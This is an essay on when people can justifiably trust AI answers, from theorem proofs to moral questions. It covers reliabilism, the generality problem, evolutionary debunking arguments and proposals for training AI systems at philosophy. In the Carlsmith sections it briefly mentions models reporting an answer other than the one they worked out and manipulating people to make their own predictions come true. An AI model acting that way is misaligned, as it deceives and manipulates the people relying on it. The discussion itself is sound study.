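The size of the gap depends on the theorem. Kurt Gödel's work implies that any claim about whole numbers that is provable with the axiom of choice is also provable from the other standard axioms alone. The claimed zeta-function result can be restated as such a claim, so doubts about choice alone are no reason to doubt it. An undetected mistake in the proof is a much more practical worry, unless one doubts far more basic axioms.

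Pluralists hold that almost every consistent mathematical theory is true of some part of mathematical reality. The two systems would then both be right, because they would describe different sets. Field agreed that a view like this would answer his challenge, since explaining consistency would then be nearly enough to explain truth. Clarke-Doane interprets pluralism's advantage as safety, because any other consistent axioms we could easily have come to believe would also have been true.

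Smith doubts that pluralism delivers even this. Suppose you could easily have become an expert who rejects pluralism and the axiom of choice. You would then insist that you were denying the same axiom that other people accept, not describing a different sort of set. If your words meant what you took them to mean, your belief would be false. To avoid this conclusion, a pluralist has to claim that you would be mistaken about what you believed, which requires a strong theory of how words get their meanings. Smith adds that we can't easily rescue safety by saying that you would have used a different method. People choose axioms partly by weighing philosophical arguments, and it is hard to say when two people who weigh them differently are using different methods.

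Learned systems don't seem to make Field's problem worse. The philosopher Øystein Linnebo describes a "Boring Explanation" of mathematicians' success, which is that they learn true axioms from their teachers and then prove what follows. This doesn't satisfactorily answer Field, because it doesn't explain how the teachers came to have true axioms. But it is a nearly complete explanation of a trained model's success, because the model got its axioms from people. Whatever explains why people's axioms are true, if they are, will also explain why the model's are.

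### Trusting a system without seeing inside it

Whether a user can justifiably rely on an answer is a more practical question than Field's. In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) defends computational reliabilism, the view that a person is justified in believing a program's output if and only if a reliable program produced it. On this view, the user doesn't have to trace how the program reached the answer.

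Durán lists three types of indicators that a program is reliable. The first is technical performance, such as error rates, testing and data handling. The second is scientific practice, including whether the program uses sound concepts and whether people with the right expertise helped to build it. The third is social, and consists of debate, replication and acceptance by the relevant communities. None of them guarantees reliability, and Durán leaves open how to weigh them when they conflict.

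Durán uses a face classifier to argue that technical performance isn't enough. In 2016 Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a network on more than 1,850 identity photographs to separate criminals from non-criminals. It reached an AUROC of 0.954. Durán takes this to mean that it was right about 95% of the time, but AUROC measures how well a classifier ranks one group above the other, not how often it is right. When Wu and Zhang retrained the network on random labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, so the original labels were related to a real pattern in the photographs. They concluded that this pattern was a law about the faces of non-criminals. Durán answers that who counts as a criminal depends on laws and social conditions, and that nobody is justified in calling a person a criminal because of facial features.

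The example supports the second type of indicator, but it isn't a case of a reliable system that fails to justify belief. A high score on one set of images may not hold on others, as with the networks that read hospital markers on X-rays, and Durán doubts that this system's score would hold on a larger and more varied set. Someone who understood crime would have had reason to doubt that in advance. Indicators of this kind matter most in hard domains, where a user often has to decide before the system has a track record.

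### Reliable over what range?

A program can also be reliable in one place and not in another. Durán cites IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments. It appeared to succeed in the United States, though reports suggest that IBM exaggerated some of its claims. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its recommendations matched the judgement of local doctors. This measures agreement more than accuracy, since local doctors can also be wrong. The philosopher Stefan Buijsman argues that any claim about reliability therefore needs a method for choosing the range of cases to measure it on.

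This is the generality problem in a practical form. Suppose a model has just proved a theorem in number theory, a checker has accepted the proof, and somebody has kept these records:

| Description of the answer | Share right in the past |
| --- | --- |
| Any answer from this model | 85% |
| An answer about mathematics | 92% |
| An answer to a research-level question in mathematics | 60% |
| A research-level answer with a checked proof | 99% |

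All four descriptions fit the new answer. The last is the best guide because it uses the most relevant information. But a narrower description can be a worse guide if too few past answers fit it, and none fit "this answer to this question". If only 20 answers fit the narrowest of the four, the margin of error for a random sample of that size is 30 percentage points, by the same inequality that gave 13.6 points for 100 questions.

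For the user, the generality problem is a familiar statistical trade-off, and a rough solution will do. A reliabilist philosopher needs more than that, because if the reliability of the process determines whether the belief is justified, there has to be a correct description of the process, not just a useful one. So the problem is a much more serious objection to a reliabilist definition of justification than to the everyday practice of consulting track records.

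### When one terrible error matters

Paul Humphreys raised a different objection, that reliability depends on the kind of errors a program makes as well as their number. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán 2025) tries to answer it. Suppose a program that identifies suspects from photographs is nearly always right, but then makes one egregious misidentification. Its success rate hardly changes, but Humphreys thinks we should stop regarding it as reliable.

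Humphreys seems right that a single error can justify a change of mind, but we can explain this without giving up on frequencies. Suppose you give a 1% chance that the program has a hidden fault, after 1,000 searches without a gross error. A faulty program would make such an error once in 1,000 searches, and a sound one once in a million. On the next search it makes one. The chance of a hidden fault is now

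$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.001}{0.01 \times 0.001 + 0.99 \times 0.000001} \approx 0.91$$

The success rate has fallen by about a tenth of a percentage point, but the chance of a hidden fault has risen from 1% to 91%. An error that sound and faulty programs make equally often would have left that chance at 1%.

Durán replies in a similar spirit. He traces gross errors to missing, incorrect or inadequate indicators of reliability, and proposes conditions for suspending, revising or overriding a judgement that a program is reliable. One of his examples is the Ariane 5 rocket, which destroyed itself about 37 seconds after launch in 1996. A number for horizontal velocity was too large for the format its guidance software used to store it. Engineers had reused the module from Ariane 4 without adequately checking that it suited the new rocket's flight. Formal verification of the module would have revealed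 the problem.

The number of past successes was a poor guide in this case because most of them came from a different rocket. The failure therefore illustrates Buijsman's problem as much as Humphreys's. A user who had asked which flights the record covered would have had a reason to worry before the launch.

The seriousness of an error also affects how reliable a system has to be before we should use it, but not how reliable it is. One wrong match in 10,000 may be acceptable in a program that sorts holiday photographs and unacceptable in one used to send people to prison.

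### Reliable answers that may not be knowledge

Suppose a lottery has a million tickets and one winner. A program that tells every ticket holder before the draw that their ticket will lose will be right 999,999 times in a million. Many philosophers would still deny that a ticket holder who relies on the program knows that their ticket will lose. Most systems that we call reliable are far less accurate than this program. High reliability therefore doesn't seem to be enough for knowledge, and some philosophers argue that generative AI could likewise be reliable without giving its users knowledge.

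Jonathan Vandenburgh argues that trusting a machine-learning system requires being in a position to know that its outputs are correct, and that such knowledge requires the system to be robust. A robust system works for the right reasons and keeps working when circumstances change. On this view, a classifier that depends on a hospital's markers would not give knowledge, even at hospitals where it happens to be accurate.

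The advice is sound, but a user can follow it without accepting the premise about knowledge. Robustness is accuracy over a wider range of cases, including ones that haven't come up yet. A hospital has reason to care about that if its patients or equipment might change. If neither would ever change, it is hard to see what the patients would lose by having correct diagnoses that fell short of knowledge. Similarly, someone deciding whether to buy a ticket can sensibly act on the lottery program's answer, whether or not it amounts to knowledge.

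Mathematics is a harder case, because mathematicians traditionally expect a proof to give a priori knowledge, which doesn't rest on observation. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to work through well over a thousand cases and prove that four colours are enough for any flat map. Many philosophers accept that this gave people mathematical knowledge, because the computer carried out steps that a person could in principle have done. A neural network that produces a theorem doesn't work this way. Humphreys calls a process epistemically opaque to someone who doesn't know all the elements that matter for justifying its result, and by that definition the network is opaque to everyone.

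Eamon Duede and Kevin Davey argue that an opaque network can still give us a priori mathematical knowledge if we attach a proof checker that automates the way people check proofs. The network's opacity then doesn't matter, because the justification comes from the checker. Others hold that without something like a proof checker, even a highly reliable language model can't justify a mathematical belief.

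Suppose Ann and Ben accept the same theorem. Ann accepts it because 99% of the model's earlier theorems were correct. Ben accepts it because a proof checker verified every step using rules he understands. Ann's reason is statistical, the same sort she might have for believing a weather forecast. Ben's is closer to an ordinary mathematical reason. He depends on the computer working properly, but a mathematician with a long proof also depends on her memory and written notes. Clarke-Doane points out that even for mainstream theorems written by people, a full formal proof is usually too long for anyone to comprehend.

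How often people in Ben's position are right depends on the checker, the axioms, and whether the formal statement matches the announced theorem, which was the point in dispute over Yang–Mills theory. It doesn't depend on whether Ben's belief is a priori. Still, Ben has a practical advantage over Ann. Her 99% comes from earlier theorems and may not apply to an unusual new one, whereas the checker applies the same rules to every proof.

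### Explaining, trusting and knowing

Explaining a system's accuracy doesn't require a theory of knowledge. We need to establish that its answers are right, find out how the data, the rewards and the checks produced them, and say why the new cases resemble the old ones. None of this changes if philosophers revise their definition of knowledge. In mathematics, a complete explanation would also have to say what makes the axioms true, but that requires a theory of mathematical truth rather than a theory of knowledge. Field was therefore right to drop the causal theory of knowledge from the challenge. He still needed an account of explanation, and Clarke-Doane, Baras and Topey disagree mainly about that.

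Justifying a user's trust also requires standards for what counts as good evidence, including how large a record must be, which cases it should cover and how much harm an error would do. Philosophers who think that justification requires seeing inside the system will set these standards higher than Durán does, so setting them requires some theory of justification. But much of that theory is widely accepted. For example, hardly anyone would say that a user may keep relying on an answer while admitting that it could only be right by luck.

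An explanation of reliability needs a theory of knowledge only if it also claims that the model or its user has knowledge. Suppose a model's proof contains two sign errors that cancel out, and a mathematician who has good reason to trust the model believes the theorem. The belief is true and justified, but most philosophers would deny that it is knowledge, because its truth is too much of an accident. Edmund Gettier made cases with this structure famous in 1963. It is even harder to say whether the model itself knows the theorem, since we would first have to decide whether it has beliefs.

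Clarke-Doane suggests that the accident in Gettier's cases may be the kind that would undermine a belief if the believer learned of it. If so, the theory of knowledge might have to start from an account of explained reliability. A mathematician can decide whether to use the zeta-function bound before either account is settled. She needs to know how likely the bound is to be right, and she would learn more about that from a careful check of the proof than from a definition of knowledge.

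## What about moral and philosophical questions that no test settles?

Careful readers will eventually find out whether the zeta-function proof is valid, but no similar check can settle whether it is wrong to eat animals, or whether a perfect copy of a person would be the same person. If a model is 95% confident that eating animals is wrong, there is no known answer to compare its judgement with, and there may never be. People have confident opinions on these questions too, and it isn't obvious why theirs would be true either.

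### Street's Darwinian dilemma

Creatures that sought out predators or attacked their own young would have left few descendants. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, argues that natural selection has strongly influenced what people value. Across times and cultures, people tend to think that their survival matters, that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that they should return favours. If people had evolved more like lions, men might feel they should kill other men's children, and women might not hold it against them. In Street's account, people inherit basic tendencies rather than a finished moral theory, and culture and reflection then develop those tendencies.

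Street argues against realism about value, the view that some things are good or wrong regardless of anyone's attitudes to them. Realists have to decide whether natural selection had anything to do with these independent truths. If it didn't, Street says, we are like someone who sets out for Bermuda and lets the wind and tides steer the boat. We might arrive, but only by luck. If each of 20 unrelated yes-or-no judgements had an even chance of being true, there would be only about a 2% chance that 15 or more were true.

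Realists could instead claim that selection favoured people who recognised moral truths. Street thinks biology has a simpler explanation. Parents who feel bound to feed their children leave more descendants, whether or not they have an independent duty to do so, so the duty adds nothing to the explanation.

Street argues that when we reflect on a moral belief, we can test it only against our other moral beliefs and the non-moral facts. Suppose someone makes ten judgements about particular cases. Seven are false and follow from a false principle, and the other three are true and conflict with it. The easiest way to become consistent is to drop those three, which leaves no true judgements. If the seven had been true and followed from a true principle, and the three had been false, the same procedure would have left only true judgements. Whether this kind of reflection makes someone's judgements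 more accurate therefore depends on whether most of them were true to begin with.

Street's solution is to give up realism. If what is valuable depends on our attitudes, it is no coincidence that the two match. Schechter, in *Explanatory Challenges in Metaethics*, thinks that evolution makes her argument vivid but isn't essential to it. Many good beliefs have causes unrelated to their subject, as when he learned about red-spotted newts because he was bored. He thinks the realist's problem is that nothing seems to explain why our moral beliefs are reliable. Field raised the same challenge about mathematics, and an AI system that never evolved would face it too.

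### Pleasure as a third factor

A falling barometer and a storm go together because low air pressure causes both, though neither causes the other. Some realists similarly use a third factor to explain why moral beliefs match moral truths. Enoch (2010), in *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism*, offers an evolutionary explanation of this kind, which starts by assuming that survival is good.

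In *Darwin and Moral Realism*, Skarsaune starts from pleasure and pain instead. Evolution led people to enjoy things that helped them reproduce, such as nourishing food, sex, their children's welfare and standing in their group. People then came to judge the things they enjoyed to be good. If pleasure is usually good for the person who feels it, these judgements are mostly true. Evolution didn't have to select for an ability to detect moral truths, because making an activity pleasant both made it good and led people to value it.

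This reply replaces many coincidences with one assumption, that pleasure is usually good and pain usually bad. If the assumption is true, so is a large group of our judgements about value. If it is false, most of our judgements about value are probably false, and Skarsaune thinks realists can readily admit this because the same would follow on any view.

One objection is that evolution would have led us to believe that pleasure is good whether or not it is. Schechter would answer that realists may use their moral beliefs here, because they are being asked to explain their reliability, not to prove it. That seems a fair defence of realism, but it is less helpful to someone deciding whether to trust a moral answer, who needs a reason to think the assumption that pleasure is good is true.

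The explanation also covers only part of morality. Skarsaune concedes that evolution may have pushed people away from the truth on other matters, though less strongly. One example is the tendency to give outsiders lower moral status, which most people he knows reject. His account works best for beliefs that hardly anyone disputes, such as that a broken leg is bad for the person who has it. People are more likely to ask an AI system how much future generations matter or whether a digital mind could have rights, and the fact that pleasure is good does little by itself to answer those questions.

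### Competence as a by-product

Matthew Adelstein, writing as Bentham's Bulldog in *Can AI do philosophy?* (2026), uses evolution to argue that AI systems might become good at philosophy. Solving puzzles about rational choice didn't help our ancestors have more children. Yet people know some things they can't check, such as that the universe didn't begin five minutes ago with false signs of age. Evolution selected for general intelligence, and philosophical ability came with it. Training an AI system to be generally intelligent might have the same effect, and developers could also train it for philosophical skill directly.

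Bentham's Bulldog thinks there is about a 60% chance that people could, in principle, build AI systems that discover the right answers to important moral questions. He thinks even systems that miss those answers would probably get closer to them than people do.

Street and Bentham's Bulldog agree that evolution didn't select for true philosophical beliefs, but they start from different assumptions. Bentham's Bulldog assumes that people have philosophical knowledge and infers that a process can produce it without selecting for it. Street asks how people could have such knowledge of value if realism were true. People reject the idea that the universe began five minutes ago partly because they prefer simple explanations, a preference that has served them well on questions they could check. That example doesn't settle the disagreement, because it is harder to name a comparable record for the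 intuition that a distant stranger's pain matters as much as a neighbour's.

The by-product argument therefore assumes that whatever makes a system accurate on checkable questions also gives it good moral starting points. Bentham's Bulldog is himself unsure of this. He writes that reasoning might only make a system's beliefs more coherent, in which case a system with the wrong starting points could remain in error.

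He also considers whether a system that feels no pain could understand why pain is bad. He replies that models pick up human intuitions from text, and that current models already produce the judgement that pointless intense pain is bad. But a good predictor of human text would produce that judgement whether or not it was true. He suggests building conscious systems to do the moral thinking if consciousness turns out to be necessary for it.

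### A ladder of judges

Recognising a great philosopher's work as good is easier than producing work of that quality. Bentham's Bulldog proposes using this difference to train AI systems. Human philosophers would grade the systems, and developers would use the grades to train systems somewhat better at philosophy than the graders. Those systems would then grade the next generation, and so on.

The plan needs every generation to be able to judge work better than its own. Imagine a scale of philosophical skill on which each judge can reliably assess work up to 10 points above its own level. Ten generations would then add 100 points. If the margin shrinks by a fifth with each generation, the total gain can never exceed

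$$10 + 8 + 6.4 + \dots = \frac{10}{1 - 0.8} = 50$$

points, however many generations there are. Bentham's Bulldog admits that the margin could run out at some point, but he would find it surprising if it stopped abruptly. Fin Moorhouse of Forethought, who interviewed him, was sceptical that such repeated self-evaluation works as well as it needs to. They also discussed whether people could even tell that a system was better at philosophy than any human. In the experiments on weak supervision, by contrast, researchers had the correct answers and could measure how much each student had improved.

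Under the proposal, the judges grade the quality of reasoning and mostly ignore whether they agree with the conclusion. This is meant to stop them from passing on their own opinions, but it also makes some errors hard to detect, because a well-reasoned argument from a false moral premise would probably get high marks. Bentham's Bulldog raises the possibility that an ideal Kantian (roughly, someone who thinks certain duties hold whatever the consequences) and an ideal utilitarian (who wants to maximise total well-being) might be equally good philosophers. The process could then lead to either view, so he suggests training several systems and trusting them only where they agree.

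Graders who also marked conclusions might penalize moral views that seem weird to them. Forethought's notes on the interview mention that selecting against such views could lock in something mediocre. In a society that took slavery for granted, graders like these would have marked down opposition to it.

### Shulman's plan

Bentham's Bulldog thinks the most promising plan is arguably one by the researcher Carl Shulman. Developers would train several superintelligent systems, each with a different "epistemic constitution", meaning a general policy on how to reason. One might give a lot of weight to intuitions about particular cases, and another might prefer simple general principles. The developers would test the systems on questions with checkable answers, in mathematics, science and forecasting, and then ask the ones that did best the questions that can't be checked.

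This is an improvement on trusting general intelligence, because it compares methods of reasoning and discards the ones with poor records. It depends on those records carrying over. Let z be how far a constitution is above the average one, in standard deviations (a measure of how much the constitutions differ). If the relation between the two kinds of accuracy is roughly linear, then

$$\mathbb{E}[z_{\text{unchecked}}] = \rho \, z_{\text{checked}}$$

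where ρ is the correlation between accuracy on checked and unchecked questions. With a correlation of 0.5, a constitution two standard deviations above average on science and forecasting should be one above average on ethics. With a correlation of zero, its record gives no reason to prefer it. Researchers could measure the correlation between mathematics and forecasting, but to measure it for ethics they would need the answers to moral questions.

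Shulman's test can rule out bad methods of reasoning, but no choice of test questions would let it distinguish between moral starting points that make no difference to any checkable answer. Two systems could reason identically except that one gives animals' suffering full weight and the other gives it none. They would make the same predictions about chemistry, elections and the weather, so they would get the same scores.

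Bentham's Bulldog acknowledges that success in checkable fields might come mostly from finding simple theories that fit the data, while success in ethics might require the right intuitions. He hopes that superintelligent systems would have better intuitions than people because they would lack common human biases, such as failing to appreciate how large a problem is.

That would help with some errors, such as caring no more about a thousand deaths than about ten, which is a mistake on almost any moral theory. But two people who understand the numbers perfectly can still disagree about how much a chicken's pain counts. Bentham's Bulldog also suggests combining the views of several of the best systems, which would reduce mistakes peculiar to one constitution but not mistakes that all the systems share.

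### Do we need to understand philosophy first?

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography, thinks too few people are asking how philosophy works. In *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023), he describes how questions about the foundations of each subject led him from science to the philosophy of science, then to probability, then to decision theory (the study of rational choice), and finally to metaphilosophy (the study of what philosophers are doing when they do philosophy). He thinks it may be very important that future AI systems are philosophically competent, and he reports making little progress on the problem alone.

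One reason to study this before relying on a system's answers is that philosophers have no agreed account of how they make progress. Scientists have at least a rough one, in which predictions fail and people abandon or repair the theories behind them. A user who reads a model's argument about personal identity can't tell whether it came from a process that tends to find the truth or from one that tends to produce impressive arguments. Training on human approval could make this worse, since it rewards both processes.

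Developers can also improve a model's mathematics and coding quickly, because automatic checks supply the rewards. Philosophy has no such checks, so a model's philosophical ability could fall behind its other abilities, a danger that Dai discussed in an interview with Forethought. People might act on a faulty moral theory for decades without noticing the fault, whereas a fault in a program often shows up when somebody runs it.

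Dai describes the positions of four people he knows, which he didn't find reassuring. One expects the first highly capable AI system to make computer copies of human minds, which could answer the philosophical questions. Another has an idea for making AI systems philosophically competent but is too busy to write it up. The other two take the problem seriously but mainly work on other things.

Bentham's Bulldog hopes that advanced AI systems will invent a good way of answering uncheckable questions. He grants that this may be circular, because designing the method might require already being able to answer the questions. That makes Dai's worry hard to dismiss. But people made progress in mathematics long before they had a satisfactory theory of proof, so progress in philosophy may not require a full theory of philosophy.

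One commenter on Dai's post objects that people are very bad at long chains of abstract reasoning without regular contact with reality, and expects to learn more philosophy by building a company than by thinking in isolation. Dai asks which philosophical questions building a company would clarify. The same commenter suspects there may be no correct way to do philosophy, just as there are no correct preferences. Dai has considered this possibility and wishes more people would study it. Another commenter points out that the problem would be more urgent if there is no correct way, because people would have to decide which methods they endorse before handing the questions to smarter systems.

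### Human-like judgement instead of accuracy

In an essay from his series on AI alignment, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, describes much of philosophy as extending familiar concepts to unfamiliar cases. People readily call an unprovoked punch wrong, but are less sure whether it is wrong to use pigs in medical experiments. Philosophers propose general principles, compare them with intuitions about cases, and revise both until they fit. Carlsmith compares this to generalisation in machine learning, with the familiar cases as the training data.

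In the case of the pigs, he isn't sure there is a single correct way to extend our moral concepts. People may still care a great deal about extending them in a particular way because that way is their own. He therefore wants AI systems to do what he calls human-like philosophy. Teaching them this may be more like bringing someone up in a culture than like teaching mathematics. He allows that some philosophical questions may have objective answers, but considers ethics the clearest candidate for a field whose questions don't.

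On this view, we should judge a system's moral answers by whether people would endorse the reasoning behind them. We could then partly check the answers, at least in principle. For example, a model could predict with 70% confidence that a certain person will oppose the experiments on pigs after a month of reading and discussion, and researchers could ask that person when the month is over. With many such predictions, they could measure the model's calibration. Bentham's Bulldog also notes that if moral truth depends on our attitudes, it should be easier for AI systems to discover.

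But the check has weaknesses. People differ in both what they value and how they reflect, so someone has to decide whose reflection counts, and Carlsmith doesn't take a stand on that. The month of discussion could also change people in ways they wouldn't have approved of beforehand. If the model takes part, it could make its own prediction come true by persuading them, so researchers would need a good account of manipulation to run the check. Manipulation is also Carlsmith's main example of a concept that AI systems will have to extend well, because a very capable system could influence people in ways that no existing rule clearly covers.

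He expects sufficiently advanced systems to know how people would extend their concepts. The difficulty will be getting them to reason that way themselves, much as a model may work out the right answer but report a different one. He doesn't think their concepts have to match ours perfectly. Two people with slightly different ideas of honesty can both behave honestly in the cases that matter, and many borderline cases have low stakes.

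### What evidence could bear on the answers?

Rewording a question can expose errors even when nobody knows the answer. Suppose researchers describe the same dilemma in ten ways, changing nothing morally important, and a model calls the act permissible in seven of them and wrong in three. If the question has one right answer, at least three of the replies are mistaken. If all ten replies matched, they could all be right or all be wrong. Consistency tests can therefore lower our trust in a system much more than they can raise it.

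Agreement between AI systems can raise trust in their judgements, depending on why they agree. Suppose a moral claim has a 50% chance of being true, and several models would all accept it 95% of the time if it were true. If they would also all accept it 90% of the time if it were false, because they learned from the same texts, their agreement raises the chance that it is true only to 51%. If they would all accept it only 20% of the time if it were false, their agreement raises that chance to 83%. Models trained by different companies are closer to the first case, since they share much of their training text and many of their errors.

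If Street is right, even models trained on the writings of separate cultures would not be fully independent, because those cultures share an evolutionary history. Agreement on something that evolution pushed people to reject, such as equal concern for outsiders, would be more informative than agreement that parents should care for their children. But even that agreement would be weak evidence if the cultures had influenced one another.

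Widespread moral disagreement is also less of a problem than it seems. In *Moral Epistemology*, Clarke-Doane (2014) points out that mathematicians who have views about which axioms are true also disagree sharply. He adds that moral disagreement more often follows personal and religious interests, so it may partly reflect bias. AI systems without such interests might agree more often, but they learn from texts written by people who have them.

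Tests that compare a model with experts measure agreement, which can differ greatly from accuracy. Let a be the share of yes-or-no questions on which a model agrees with a panel of philosophers, and m the share on which the panel is right. If the model agrees equally often whether the panel is right or wrong, then

$$\text{accuracy} = a\,m + (1-a)(1-m)$$

A model that agrees with the panel 90% of the time is right on 74% of the questions if the panel is right on 80%, and on 34% if the panel is right on 30%. A model that was always right would agree with the better panel only 80% of the time, so ranking models by agreement would put it below the first model.

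The same caution applies to the 2025 experiment by Wen, Ankner and colleagues, in which a model's own labels for which of two chatbot replies was better scored slightly higher than labels from individual people. The benchmark's standard came from human preferences, so the result shows how well the model matched them. Bentham's Bulldog's impression is that current models answer philosophical questions better than most undergraduates and somewhat worse than doctoral students. This is one reader's view of how well the models argue, and it doesn't show how often their conclusions are true.

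The best evidence would be AI systems' record on questions that were once philosophical and later became checkable, such as whether matter consists of atoms. Developers could train systems with different epistemic constitutions only on texts from before the decisive experiments, then see which ones favoured the right answer. This would give a rough estimate of the correlation that Shulman's plan depends on. But these questions became checkable because they had observable consequences, and ethical questions may have none. Carlsmith writes that researchers can grade predictions about the near future to learn about predictions for the distant future, but that ethics never provides feedback of this kind.

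Developers could run a similar test for moral change by training a system only on texts from a time when most writers accepted slavery. If it concluded that slavery was wrong, almost everyone would count that as a success. But they would be judging it by their own moral belief, so the result wouldn't persuade someone who doubted all moral beliefs. It should carry some weight with people who are more certain that slavery is wrong than of any theory about how anyone could know it.
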